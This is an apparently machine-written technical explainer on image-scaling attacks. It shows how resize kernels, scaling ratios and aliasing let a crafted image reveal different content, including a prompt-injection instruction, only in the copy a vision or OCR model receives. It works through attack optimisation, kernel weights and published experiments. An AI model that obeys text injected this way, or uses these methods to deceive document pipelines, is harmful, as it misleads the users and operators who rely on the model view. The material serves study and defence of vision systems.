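# Resize kernels and image patterns that appear only after preprocessing for OCR and vision models

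## Why a model and a person can see different images

Vision models and text-recognition systems usually work on a resized copy of an image. Resizing an ordinary photograph nearly always preserves what it shows. But many resize methods use only some of the original pixels, so a person who knows the method can prepare an image whose content changes when software shrinks it. Researchers call this an image-scaling attack.

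In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed that resizing can give a model a different image from the one a person sees. They prepared a 672×224-pixel picture that looks to a person like a sheep and gave it to a sample classification program that comes with Caffe, a deep-learning framework. The program's model accepts only 224×224 pixels, so Caffe resized the picture first. The resized copy showed a wolf, and the model labelled it a white wolf with a score of 0.8890.

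The model made no mistake here. Xiao and colleagues also ran the program on a plain 224×224 picture of the wolf, and the five highest scores matched those for the crafted file to four decimal places. They did the same with a cat concealed in a sheep. This second case is more persuasive because the model does badly even on the plain cat picture. Its top guess was a lynx, at 0.1312, followed by a weasel, and its fourth was a tub. The crafted file produced the same guesses with the same scores, which would be very hard to explain if it worked by confusing the model. Resizing had removed the sheep before the image reached the model's first layer.

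The sheep disappeared when the picture was resized from 672 to 224 pixels along one side and left unchanged along the other. The scaling ratio β, which is the source length divided by the output length, was 3 on the first side and 1 on the second. Caffe resizes with OpenCV, an image-processing library whose default method nominally blends neighbouring pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues found in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that at odd whole-number ratios OpenCV in effect copies single pixels instead. At β = 3 it keeps one line of pixels in every three and ignores the other two. The ignored two thirds of the file could therefore show a person a sheep without affecting the resized copy, and the remaining third was enough to hold a complete wolf.

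### From the file to the model tensor

Documents go through the same kind of resize. Suppose a customer uploads a 2481×3507-pixel photo of an insurance claim form. *Index-Preserving Lightweight Token Pruning for Efficient Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives this size for an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch. The uploaded file, as a person sees it at full size, is the source image.

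An OCR (optical character recognition) system might read the form. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, define OCR as faithful transcription. The system should reconstruct all the text, notation and document structure visible in the source image, and every element of the output must be verifiable against that image. If the resized copy contains a word that the source does not, the system may transcribe the copy correctly and still fail this standard.

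A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, might read the form instead. Its vision encoder turns the image into visual tokens, a learned projector fits these to a language model, and the language model writes the answer. Many recent OCR systems are VLMs. They bring a further risk called prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction from its user. A form that looks harmless at full size could contain such an instruction in a line of text that appears only in the resized copy.

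An image file goes through a series of operations before it reaches the model. Hugging Face's *Image processors*, part of the documentation for a widely used model library, explains that these operations are meant to make the input match the images on which the developers pretrained the model. Each model comes with a configuration file that contains the settings. The tensor-producing path is the full ordered list of operations, with their settings and library versions.

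The software first decodes the JPEG or PNG into a grid of pixels with red, green and blue values. If the customer sent a PDF, the software turns each page into an image, as the claims system in *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Stage Claim Document Understanding* (2026) does.

The next step is resizing. That claims system, whose inputs are mostly scans and photographs, reduces large pages to 1024 pixels to save time and memory. If 1024 refers to the longer side, β is about 3.4 for the claim form. What remains of the original image depends on the resize kernel, the weighting function that sets how much each nearby source pixel contributes to an output pixel. The model view is the set of resized pixels that the model works from, before normalisation.

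Different models can receive different images of the same page. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) lists the input sizes of several vision encoders, and division gives the resize ratios for the claim form.

| Encoder | Model view of the form | β across | β down |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 224×224 | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| oCLIP | 512×512 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| SAM | 1024×1024 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| SigLIP 2 (flexible version) | 2481×3507 | 1 | 1 |

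The fixed sizes also squash a tall page into a square. Twelve-point type at 300 dots per inch is about 50 pixels high, but it shrinks to roughly three pixels in the image CLIP receives. Li and colleagues warn that early encoders, which worked at 224 to 384 pixels, could miss small characters and fine table lines.

Two models in the same system can receive the same image at different sizes. The system in *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) passes each image to Grounding DINO, which locates the objects that a phrase describes, and to a Qwen VLM. Preprocessing for Grounding DINO targets a shorter side of 800 pixels, while the Qwen VLM has a limit of 1,048,576 total pixels. Grounding DINO would receive the claim form at 800×1131, and the Qwen VLM would receive it at roughly 860×1220. Limits can also differ within a model family. Keras, another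 deep-learning library, documents a default limit of 16,777,216 pixels for Qwen3.5, so the form, which has 8.7 million pixels, would not need to be reduced.

Some pipelines crop after resizing. A PyTorch example that Xiao and colleagues reprint scales the shorter side to 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224×224. On the claim form, this removes nearly a fifth of the height from the top and the same amount from the bottom, so a letterhead or signature may never reach the model.

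Other pipelines cut a large image into tiles that the encoder handles one at a time. The models in *Qianfan-VL* (2025) use up to twelve tiles of 448×448 pixels, plus a global snapshot, which is the entire image shrunk to 448×448. The form still has to shrink before the tiles can cover it, because twelve tiles hold only about 2.4 million pixels. The snapshot shrinks it much further, with β at 5.5 horizontally and 7.8 vertically. A pattern could therefore show clearly in the snapshot without appearing in any tile.

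The software then normalises the pixel values by dividing each by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1, then subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. One Qwen3-VL configuration on Hugging Face sets both constants to 0.5, which turns white into 1 and black into −1. Grounding DINO uses different constants for each colour channel, and white becomes about 2.25 in the red channel. In either case, anyone who has the constants can reverse the arithmetic and see the same picture.

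Last, the preprocessing code or the model cuts the picture into patches, squares usually 14 or 16 pixels wide. A tile of H×W pixels yields HW/P² patches of P×P pixels. As *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) explains, VLMs then commonly merge each D×D block of patches, which leaves HW/(D²P²) visual tokens. A 448×448 tile with 14-pixel patches gives 1,024 patches and, with 2×2 merging, 256 tokens. The model tensor is the array of numbers that enters the model's first layer after all the resizing, cropping, tiling and normalisation.

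Token counts help explain why operators still shrink pages for models that accept almost any image size. According to *VTCBench* (2025), an 896×896 image uses 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, which has larger patches. By Qwen3-VL's formula, the claim form would use about 8,500 tokens at full size and about 1,000 if shrunk to a million pixels.

### Two ways for a pattern to appear

Resizing can make new content appear in the picture through two mechanisms. Normalising and patching leave the picture intact, and cropping can only remove content.

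A kernel-dependent pattern, such as the wolf, appears because a particular kernel uses some source pixels and leaves out others. A simple example is a white strip in which every third column is black. A kernel that copies only the black columns produces solid black, one that copies only the columns next to them produces pure white, and one that averages each group of three columns produces light grey.

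A size-dependent pattern becomes readable when any sound kernel makes the image small enough, much as the dots of a newspaper photograph merge into a face at arm's length. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated textured scenes with this property. In more than half of their test cases, VLMs failed to recover the embedded text at 512×512 pixels but recovered it after the image was reduced to 64×64 with Lanczos, a well-regarded kernel. The effect was weak at 224 to 336 pixels. A better kernel fixes the wolf image but helps much less here, because the small copy is a fair summary of the large picture.

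### The preview is a third image

When the customer uploads the form, the chat window may show a thumbnail. The browser or app made that thumbnail with its own kernel and to its own size, so a person who inspects it hasn't checked the source image or the model view.

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) presents a picture that shows different things at different sizes. At its full size of 3744×6660 pixels, it shows a sloth. Reduced with TensorFlow's default settings to 299×299, the input size of the Inception V3 classifier, it shows a shark. Another version also shows a boat at 224×224, the input size of the VGG16 classifier. At one pixel above or below 299, traces of the shark remain only in the corners, so a preview 300 pixels wide would show a sloth almost everywhere while the model received a shark. Lohn observes that people tend to look at images at full or intermediate sizes,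 where this picture looks harmless.

A full-size display does not show what the model receives. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the high-resolution image while the model worked from a reduced one, and that Google's Gemini command-line tool displayed no preview at all. Xiao and colleagues warn that two people may also see different content in the same crafted document if their browsers scale it differently.

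### Adversarial examples, faint text and hidden data

This attack differs from an adversarial example, in which small changes to an image exploit the weights a model has learned. Both can produce the same wrong label, but a person who looked at the model view of an adversarial image of a sheep would still see a sheep, whereas a person who looked at the model view in the 2019 example would see a wolf and agree with the model. The attacker needs to know the resize method and the output size, but nothing about the model. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would succeed even against a network immune to adversarial examples, because the resized copy can be a perfect picture of the wrong thing. Training a more robust model is therefore no defence. Keeping the resize settings secret is also a poor defence. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) note in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling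 Attacks in Machine Learning* that there are few possible configurations compared with a network's parameters, and that an attacker can work them out by sending queries.

Faint text, such as white letters on white paper or letters a shade darker than their background, differs from these patterns because it is in the source image from the start. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) studies this case, using instructions written as ordinary letters across a photograph of a tiger. The attack itself also limits how far any pixel may depart from the original. Zooming in or raising the contrast can reveal faint text, and removing the resize from the pipeline does not remove it. Zooming in on a kernel-dependent pattern shows a regular grid of odd pixels and no letters. Size-dependent patterns are harder to distinguish from faint text. Zhao and colleagues required only that a VLM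 fail to recover the text at 512 pixels, and they explicitly make no claim that a person could not see it. Some of their images may well count as faint text to an attentive viewer.

Steganography hides data inside an innocent-looking file, and recovering the data requires a decoder. Xiao and colleagues write that the person hiding the data typically uses a special coding scheme and keeps it secret. In an image-scaling attack, the victim's own resize function decodes the hidden image without a key. Lohn calls the technique "very ill-suited for steganography" because the embedded picture is much easier to detect and decode than with many alternatives. Investigators can therefore see what the model received by resizing the source image with the same library version and settings.

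## How a resize kernel chooses which pixels count

Resizing computes each output pixel as a weighted average of some of the source pixels. The sizes of the two images, the positions at which the software samples the source, and the resize kernel determine which pixels are included and how much each one counts, regardless of what the picture shows.

### Ratio, position and width

When a single row of n pixels is resized to n′ pixels, the scaling ratio is β = n/n′. Reducing twelve pixels to three gives β = 4, so each output pixel has to represent four source pixels.

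The software then needs a position in the source for each output pixel. Imagine stretching the short row until it is as long as the source row. Output pixel p, counting from 0, now covers β source pixels, and its centre lies (p + 0.5)β from the left edge. Source pixel 0 has its own centre half a pixel from the edge, a convention set out in Pillow's *Concepts*, part of the documentation for a widely used Python image library. Subtracting that half turns the distance into a pixel number:

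g(p) = (p + 0.5)β − 0.5

Quiring and colleagues list this formula for OpenCV, and Lohn uses the same mapping in different notation. For the twelve-pixel row it gives positions 1.5, 5.5 and 9.5, each in the middle of a block of four. Some software uses g(p) = pβ instead, which gives 0, 4 and 8, the first pixel of each block. Hardly anyone would notice a shift of a pixel and a half in a photograph, but it can change the entire set of pixels that count toward the output.

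The kernel, written w, supplies the weights. A source pixel u lies at a distance g(p) − u from the sampling position, and its weight is w(g(p) − u). The software multiplies each pixel value s(u) by its weight, adds the products and divides by the sum of the weights:

d(p) = Σ w(g(p) − u)·s(u) ÷ Σ w(g(p) − u)

The division ensures that a plain grey row stays the same grey. In signal processing, this sliding weighted sum is a convolution.

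The kernel width σ is the length of source row over which the weights can be nonzero. The software in effect places a window of width σ at the first position, moves it along by β, and repeats. If σ is smaller than β, pixels that fall in the gaps between windows have no effect on the output.

Two dimensions add little that is new, because libraries such as OpenCV and Pillow resize an image horizontally and then vertically. Quiring and colleagues write the whole operation as a product of three matrices:

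D = L·S·R

Here S is the source image, with m rows and n columns, and D is the output, with m′ rows and n′ columns. R has n rows and n′ columns, and each of its columns contains the horizontal weights for one output column. L has m′ rows and m columns and does the same job vertically. Written out for one output pixel, the product is

D(p,q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ L(p,i)·S(i,j)·R(j,q)

so source pixel (i,j) has weight L(p,i)·R(j,q) in output pixel (p,q). If column i of L or row j of R contains only zeros, that source pixel cannot affect the output at all. Rounding aside, the operation is also linear. Adding a change Δ to the source image adds exactly L·Δ·R to the output.

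### The common kernels

In the formulas below, x is the absolute distance in source pixels from the sampling position. The weight is zero beyond the stated range.

| Kernel | Weight at distance x | Width σ |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1 for x up to 0.5 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 1 − x for x up to 1 | 2 |
| Bicubic | (a + 2)x³ − (a + 3)x² + 1 for x up to 1; ax³ − 5ax² + 8ax − 4a for x from 1 to 2 | 4 |
| Lanczos | sinc(x)·sinc(x/n) for x below n | 2n |
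| Area | 1/β for x up to β/2 | β |

Nearest-neighbor scaling copies one pixel. When the position falls exactly halfway between two pixels, the definition in Quiring and colleagues picks the higher-numbered one. Bilinear weights fall off in a straight line, so the kernel is a triangle. The bicubic formula has a free parameter a, which is commonly −0.5, −0.75 or −1.0 according to *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021). In the Lanczos formula, sinc(x) means sin(πx)/(πx), with sinc(0) = 1, and n is a small whole number unrelated to the row length. Area scaling takes a plain average of the block of pixels that the output pixel covers.

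Bicubic and Lanczos kernels give negative weights to pixels at some distances, so making one of those pixels darker makes the output brighter. Negative weights sharpen edges, but they can also push a result outside the range from 0 to 255, and the software then has to clip it.

The nearest, bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels all have a weight of 1 at distance 0 and a weight of 0 at every other whole-number distance. This suits interpolation, which estimates values between known pixels, for example when enlarging a picture. If the position falls exactly on a known pixel, the best estimate is that pixel's value, so its neighbours should get no weight. When an image shrinks, the same zero weights discard neighbours that the output pixel is supposed to represent.

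### Stretching the kernel by β

Antialiasing keeps pixels from being skipped by widening the kernel in proportion to the downscaling ratio β. The software replaces w(x) with w(x/β), which increases the kernel's width from σ to σβ, and again divides by the sum of the weights. At β = 4, a bilinear kernel is 8 source pixels wide instead of 2, and a bicubic kernel is 16 wide instead of 4. Neighbouring windows then overlap, so no pixel falls between them. Stretching the nearest kernel this way gives area scaling, so area scaling needs no separate antialiased version. Enlarging an image needs no stretching, because every source pixel is already close to some sampling position.

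From here on, "plain" means a kernel that keeps the same width when the image shrinks. The plain and stretched versions of a kernel often have the same name, so "bilinear" in a configuration file may mean either. The difference between the two versions is usually much larger than the difference between kernels such as bilinear and bicubic.

Said (2023), in *New Filters for Image Interpolation and Resizing*, calls it a mistake to shrink images with interpolation kernels without this extra smoothing, and reports finding the mistake even in commercial products. Pillow also worked this way until version 2.7.0. According to that version's release notes, the bilinear and bicubic filters had always used fixed blocks of 2×2 and 4×4 source pixels, which gave unsatisfactory results when shrinking images. The developers replaced them with kernels that use all the source pixels. The new filters can be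 slower, according to the notes, but the quality of the old ones was close to that of nearest-neighbor.

The plain versions exist partly because they are fast. A plain bilinear resize to 224×224 reads four pixels for each output pixel, however large the upload is, while the work for a stretched kernel grows with the size of the source image.

### Twelve pixels reduced to three

In a row of twelve pixels, every pixel has the value 200 except pixel 6, which is black (0). When the row is reduced to three pixels, the middle output pixel has its centre at 5.5, halfway between pixels 5 and 6. The table gives every weight that goes into that output pixel. Pixels 0, 1, 10 and 11 have zero weight in all of these methods.

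| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, at pixel centres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest, at floor(pβ) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Plain bilinear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Plain bicubic, a = −0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.094 | 0.594 | 0.594 | −0.094 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| Plain Lanczos, n = 3 | 0 | 0.024 | −0.136 | 0.611 | 0.611 | −0.136 | 0.024 | 0 | 78 |
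| Area | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Antialiased bilinear | 1/32 | 3/32 | 5/32 | 7/32 | 7/32 | 5/32 | 3/32 | 1/32 | 156 |

Since every other pixel is 200, the output is 200 × (1 − the weight of pixel 6). Nearest-neighbour sampling at pixel centres has a tie between pixels 5 and 6 and selects pixel 6, so the output is 0. The other convention selects pixel floor(1 × 4) = 4, so the output is 200. Plain bilinear averages pixels 5 and 6 because each is 0.5 away, so the output is 100.

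For plain bicubic, pixels 5 and 6 are again at distance 0.5, where the formula gives 1.25 × 0.125 − 2.25 × 0.25 + 1 = 0.59375. Pixels 4 and 7 are at distance 1.5, where it gives −0.75 × (3.375 − 11.25 + 12 − 4) = −0.09375. The four weights add up to 1, and the output is 200 × 0.40625 = 81.25.

For antialiased bilinear, the distances are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 on each side. Dividing them by β gives 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and subtracting those from 1 gives weights of 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The eight weights add up to 4, so the software divides each by 4 to get 7/32, 5/32, 3/32 and 1/32. The output is 200 × 25/32 = 156.25.

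The average of the source row is about 183. Area scaling returns 200, 150 and 200, which have the same average. Two different methods are called "nearest". The one that samples at pixel centres returns 200, 0 and 200, so a black pixel that occupied one twelfth of the row now occupies a third of it. The one that samples at floor(pβ) drops the black pixel.

With the plain kernels, the result depends heavily on where a detail falls. If the black pixel moves one place to the right, to pixel 7, nearest at pixel centres rises from 0 to 200, and plain bilinear from 100 to 200. Plain bicubic rises from 81 to about 219, brighter than anything in the row, because pixel 7 has a negative weight. Area stays at 150, and antialiased bilinear rises only from 156 to about 169.

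With the black pixel back at 6, antialiased bilinear lowers the right-hand output to about 193 because its stretched kernel reaches pixel 6. Every other method in the table leaves both outer outputs at 200. With antialiased bilinear, someone who changes pixel 6 to control one output pixel therefore changes another as well.

### The share of an image that counts

In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical shares multiply. Quiring and colleagues give an upper bound on r, the share of source pixels that a resize considers:

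r ≤ (σₕ·σᵥ)/(βₕ·βᵥ)

The subscripts stand for horizontal and vertical. At β = 8 in both directions, each output pixel represents a block of 8×8 = 64 source pixels. Nearest-neighbor uses 1 of the 64, plain bilinear uses 2×2 = 4, and plain bicubic uses 4×4 = 16. So plain bilinear skips almost 94% of the source pixels, and plain bicubic skips 75%.

Doubling β cuts the share of pixels used to a quarter. When shrinking the claim form to CLIP's input size, nearest-neighbor uses 0.6% of the page's pixels, plain bilinear 2.3%, and plain bicubic about 9%.

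For a stretched kernel, the bound exceeds one because each pixel falls in several windows. With antialiased bilinear, σ is 2β in each direction and the formula gives 4, so a source pixel contributes to about four output pixels on average.

The bound counts pixels without weighting them, so it looks too reassuring for bicubic. At β = 8, a plain bicubic resize reads a quarter of the image, or 16 pixels in every 64, but the four nearest the sampling position largely determine the output. Those four have a weight of about 0.35 each, or 1.41 together, while the other twelve add up to −0.41.

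Lohn measured the weights directly in a reduction from 100×100 pixels to 5×5, where β = 20. He switched on one source pixel at a time and recorded the brightness of a single output pixel. Without antialiasing, four source pixels contributed a quarter each, and the other 9,996 contributed nothing. With antialiasing, each pixel in a wide patch contributed a small amount. For a triangle kernel, the formula predicts a patch of 40×40 = 1,600 pixels, each with a weight of at most 0.25%. This kind of test needs only the resize function's inputs and outputs, so it works even when the documentation is vague about the kernel.

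### Why odd ratios leave a single pixel

In the wolf example, where β was 3, OpenCV's bilinear method copied single pixels although its formula blends two per axis. The explanation is in the sampling position. Any odd whole number can be written as β = 2z + 1, where z is a whole number. Then

g(p) = (p + 0.5)(2z + 1) − 0.5 = pβ + z

which is itself a whole number. The position falls exactly on the centre of source pixel pβ + z. That pixel has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. Its neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on, where the kernel is zero. At β = 3 the copied pixels are 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on.

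Plain bicubic and plain Lanczos behave the same way at these ratios because their kernels are also zero at the other whole-number distances, so switching from bilinear to bicubic would not have changed the wolf. At even ratios the position falls halfway between two pixels, as in the twelve-pixel row, and plain bilinear averages the two. At ratios that are not whole numbers, the position shifts relative to the pixel grid, so the weights vary from one output pixel to the next. Software that uses g(p) = pβ copies single pixels at every whole-number ratio.

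A stretched kernel avoids this weakness. At β = 3, antialiased bilinear resizing gives five neighbouring pixels the weights 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

Whoever uploads an image usually chooses its dimensions, which determine β when the output size is fixed. Quiring and colleagues point out that an attacker can use this to force nearest-neighbour behaviour on a system configured for bilinear, bicubic or Lanczos. The configuration file then names the kernel correctly but is misleading about how the system samples the image.

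### Aliasing

Skipping pixels does little harm to most photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and any one of them can represent the block. It fails where the picture changes quickly from one pixel to the next. The sampling theorem of Nyquist and Shannon says how quickly is too quickly. One can reconstruct a signal from evenly spaced samples only if the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal:

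f_T ≥ 2·f_max

In an image, frequency is how many times a pattern of light and dark repeats per pixel. A resize takes one sample every β source pixels, so its sampling rate f_T is 1/β. The finest pattern it can represent repeats 1/(2β) times per source pixel, or once every 2β source pixels. At β = 4, it can represent stripes only if they repeat at most once every eight source pixels.

Finer stripes appear in the output as a coarser pattern that fits the samples equally well, an effect called aliasing. Suppose every fifth column of a picture is black, starting with column 0, and the rest have the value 200. The stripes repeat every five pixels, which is too fine for β = 4. Nearest sampling at pixel centres reads columns 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, of which only column 10 is black. The output has one black column in every five, and each output column represents four source columns, so the false stripes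 are four times as far apart as the real ones, relative to the size of the picture.

The remedy is to blur away detail that is too fine before sampling. A stretched kernel blurs and samples in one operation. It acts as a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and suppresses fast ones, and a wider kernel suppresses more. The ideal filter is an infinitely wide sinc function, which practical kernels can only approximate.

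The striped picture shows how good the different compromises are. These are the values of five successive output columns, after which the pattern repeats:

| Method | Five successive outputs | Difference between lightest and darkest |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, at pixel centres | 200, 200, 0, 200, 200 | 200 |
| Plain bilinear | 200, 100, 100, 200, 200 | 100 |
| Area | 150, 150, 150, 150, 200 | 50 |
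| Antialiased bilinear | 162.5, 156.25, 156.25, 162.5, 162.5 | 6.25 |

A correct small copy would be an even grey of 160, the average of the source. Antialiased bilinear scaling comes close. Area scaling weights every pixel equally but still leaves a faint false stripe, because its sharp-edged window contains a black column in only four out of five positions.

Parmar and colleagues observed the same ranking with a picture of concentric circles that get finer towards the edge, reduced from 200×200 pixels to 40×40. Nearest sampling and the plain kernels produced a grid of extra circles. With stretched bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels, the fine outer circles correctly faded to grey. Area scaling fell in between and left some extra circles. The researchers also shrank 300 photographs of faces, enlarged them again and measured how closely the results matched the originals. The stretched kernels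 did better than the plain ones, and the gap widened as the reduction ratio increased. At a ratio of 64, the plain kernels' results were close to those of nearest sampling.

Resizing damages documents more than faces because text and ruled lines consist of abrupt changes. At the earlier example's ratio of about 3.4, plain bilinear uses two of every 3.4 rows of pixels on the claim form. If table lines one pixel thick fall at random heights, about four in ten would vanish from the model view, while others would come out nearly black. A stretched kernel would leave all of them visible but pale. Even without an attacker, an OCR system could lose the boundary between two rows of a table.

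### The root cause of image-scaling attacks

An attacker can produce aliasing deliberately. Xiao and colleagues traced the attack to what they called data under-sampling. In a later analysis, published in 2020, Quiring and colleagues identified the root cause of the vulnerability as the interaction between downsampling and convolution, that is, between the step β and the window σ.

A resize kernel computes each output pixel as a weighted average of the input pixels in a window. Pixels near the centre of a window have high weights, those near its edge have low weights, and those between windows have none. If the pixels with high weights are sparse, somebody can determine the whole output by changing only those. A person viewing the image at full size still sees the original picture, because the other pixels are unchanged and the grid of changed pixels is fine enough to overlook.

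Quiring and colleagues call this "targeted aliasing". The false pattern in the striped picture arose by accident from the spacing, but an attacker chooses the value of each sampled pixel, so the output can be any picture.

Sparsity depends on the scaling ratio β and the kernel width σ, and the paper varies them separately while hiding a picture of a cat in another image. With σ = 1, the cat was invisible in the full-size image at β = 4. At β = 1.3 the full-size image was a mixture of the two pictures, and at β = 1 the attack failed because the image wasn't being shrunk. With β fixed at 4, the cat became visible when the kernel was widened to σ = 2, and at σ = 4 the attack had to alter every pixel. Any resize method, not just bilinear or bicubic, is vulnerable if the share of pixels with high weights is small enough, so a developer can check a new method by calculating its weights.

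### Two goals in conflict

In an image-scaling attack, the resized copy must match a picture the attacker has chosen, and the uploaded file must still look like an innocent picture. If the file didn't have to look innocent, the attacker could simply upload the chosen picture.

Call the innocent picture C, the chosen small picture T and the change Δ. The uploaded source image is then C + Δ. (The research papers use the word "source" for C and call the uploaded file the attack image.) Quiring and colleagues state the task as a constrained optimisation problem:

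minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(C + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The optimisation minimises the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, a rough measure of how visible the change is. No pixel of the resized copy may differ from T by more than a small tolerance ε, and every pixel of C + Δ must stay between 0 and 255.

Xiao and colleagues call this the strong form of the attack, because the attacker specifies both pictures. In the weak form, the attacker specifies only T, and the uploaded file may look like anything, even noise. The weak form is easier to achieve but easier for a person to spot.

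The twelve-pixel row shows why dense weights bring the two requirements into conflict. Suppose all twelve pixels are 200 and the middle output has to become 0. With nearest sampling, one pixel has to become black, and with plain bilinear, pixels 5 and 6 do. With area scaling, pixels 4 to 7 must all be black, because an average of non-negative values is zero only if every value is zero. With antialiased bilinear, pixels 2 to 9 must be black. Changing eight of the twelve pixels would be obvious at full size, and it would also darken the other two outputs below 200.

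Suppose β is 8 and every pixel of the small copy has to move by 100 levels. Nearest sampling requires a change of 100 levels in 1 of every 64 pixels in the large image, and plain bilinear requires it in 4 of every 64. Area scaling requires an average change of 100 levels across the entire image. A common measure of similarity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is calculated from the mean squared pixel difference and is higher for images that are more alike. The PSNR is about 26 decibels for nearest sampling, 20 for bilinear and 8 for area scaling if the change is spread evenly. Spreading it unevenly increases the mean squared difference and lowers the PSNR further. Quiring and colleagues regard values above 25 as a strong match and count an attack as a failure below 15.

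To test the theory on people, they also paired 600 photographs with randomly chosen targets at ratios between 2 and 10, then asked 36 participants what they could see in a sample of the resulting full-size images. With the plain kernels in OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed the hidden picture in most images once the ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's stretched bilinear and bicubic kernels, they noticed it every time.

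The same experiment shows that antialiasing does not prevent an attacker from choosing the small copy. The attack images made for Pillow nearly always produced the intended small picture, and an image classifier recognised the target in 87% of cases for bilinear and in practically all cases for bicubic. At β = 8 there are 64 source values for every output value, so a great many different source images lead to any given small copy, whichever kernel the software uses. Dense weights do force the chosen content into the full-size image, where a person who looks at the file can see it. If nobody looks at the file, as in a fully automatic claims system, this gives no protection.

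The conflict also requires that C and T still differ once the fine detail is gone. If the broad areas of light and dark in C already resemble T, C needs very little change, and even a well-designed kernel will produce T.

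## Patterns that appear at small sizes whatever the kernel

A correct resize can also reveal a pattern. If someone draws one picture in broad areas of light and dark and covers it with another in fine detail, an antialiased resize removes the fine detail and leaves the first picture visible.

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, described how to build a picture that people interpret differently from near and far. In one example, a stern woman's face becomes an angry man's when the viewer steps back a few metres. The method takes the coarse part of one picture and the fine part of another and adds them:

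H = I₁·G₁ + I₂·(1 − G₂)

I₁ is the picture for distant viewing, I₂ is the picture for close viewing, and G₁ and G₂ are low-pass filters. The multiplication acts on the pictures' frequencies, not their pixels. Each filter has a cut-off, the frequency at which it halves the strength of a pattern. One of the paper's examples uses cut-offs of 16 cycles per image for I₁ and 24 for I₂. This unit counts how often light and dark alternate across the entire picture, so it doesn't depend on the file's pixel count.

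The sampling theorem limits a copy N pixels wide to N/2 cycles per image, which gives a rough idea of when each picture will be visible. A 32-pixel copy stops at 16 cycles, so it keeps most of the coarse picture and only a weak remnant of the fine one. A 224-pixel copy goes up to 112 cycles and still contains enough fine detail to mask the coarse picture. The limit depends on the output size, so every kernel that removes frequencies above it leaves much the same coarse picture.

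People who stand close tend to overlook the coarse picture. Oliva and colleagues report that when one interpretation dominates, viewers find it almost impossible to switch to the other without moving. The coarse picture then looks like noise or shading, especially if its edges line up with edges in the fine picture. Symmetry or repetition in the coarse picture makes it easier to notice.

### Block averages under a strong texture

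Here is a row of 24 pixels in six blocks of four:

| Block | Pixel values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220, 100, 100, 220 | 160 |
| 2 | 100, 220, 220, 100 | 160 |
| 3 | 40, 160, 160, 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 160, 40, 160, 40 | 100 |
| 5 | 100, 100, 220, 220 | 160 |
| 6 | 220, 220, 100, 100 | 160 |

The coarse structure is a dark stroke in blocks 3 and 4, which are 60 levels darker on average than the rest. The texture is twice as strong. Every block contains pixels that differ by 120 levels, and many pixels in the stroke are lighter than pixels in the background. Reducing the row to six pixels (β = 4) gives:

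| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, at pixel centres | 100 | 220 | 160 | 160 | 220 | 100 |
| Plain bilinear | 100 | 220 | 160 | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Area | 160 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Antialiased bilinear | 147 | 160 | 115 | 96 | 156 | 169 |

In this example, the better kernels reveal the hidden picture. Area scaling cancels the texture exactly because the light and dark pixels balance within each block. Antialiased bilinear leaves a little texture, but the two middle pixels are clearly the darkest. Nearest and plain bilinear keep so much of the texture that the stroke is lost.

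The effect is stronger in two dimensions. At β = 8, area scaling averages 64 source pixels for each output pixel. If the texture moved each source pixel up or down by 60 levels at random, the average would typically be off by only 60/√64 = 7.5 levels. A stroke much fainter than 60 levels could then become visible.

### Pictures of one object that shrink into another

*Resolution Attack* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to produce such pictures automatically. Its main test used 1,000 images meant to show one thing at 512×512, such as a lion, a monkey or a shoe, and a dog when reduced to 64×64. The researchers gave both versions to ordinary classifiers and to several models that combine images and text. The classifiers' standard preprocessing resized each version again to the size the model needed.

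| Model | Large image recognised as intended | Small copy recognised as a dog |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| Inception V3 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| EfficientNet | 89.6% | 67.3% |
| CLIP | 92.1% | 34.9% |
| LLaVA 1.5, a VLM | 71.8% | 68.9% |

ResNet-50 takes 224×224 pixels, so its preprocessing reduced the large images by more than half. The model still classified most of them as the intended lion or shoe. It generally classified only the 64-pixel copies as the dog, even though preprocessing enlarged those copies before classification.

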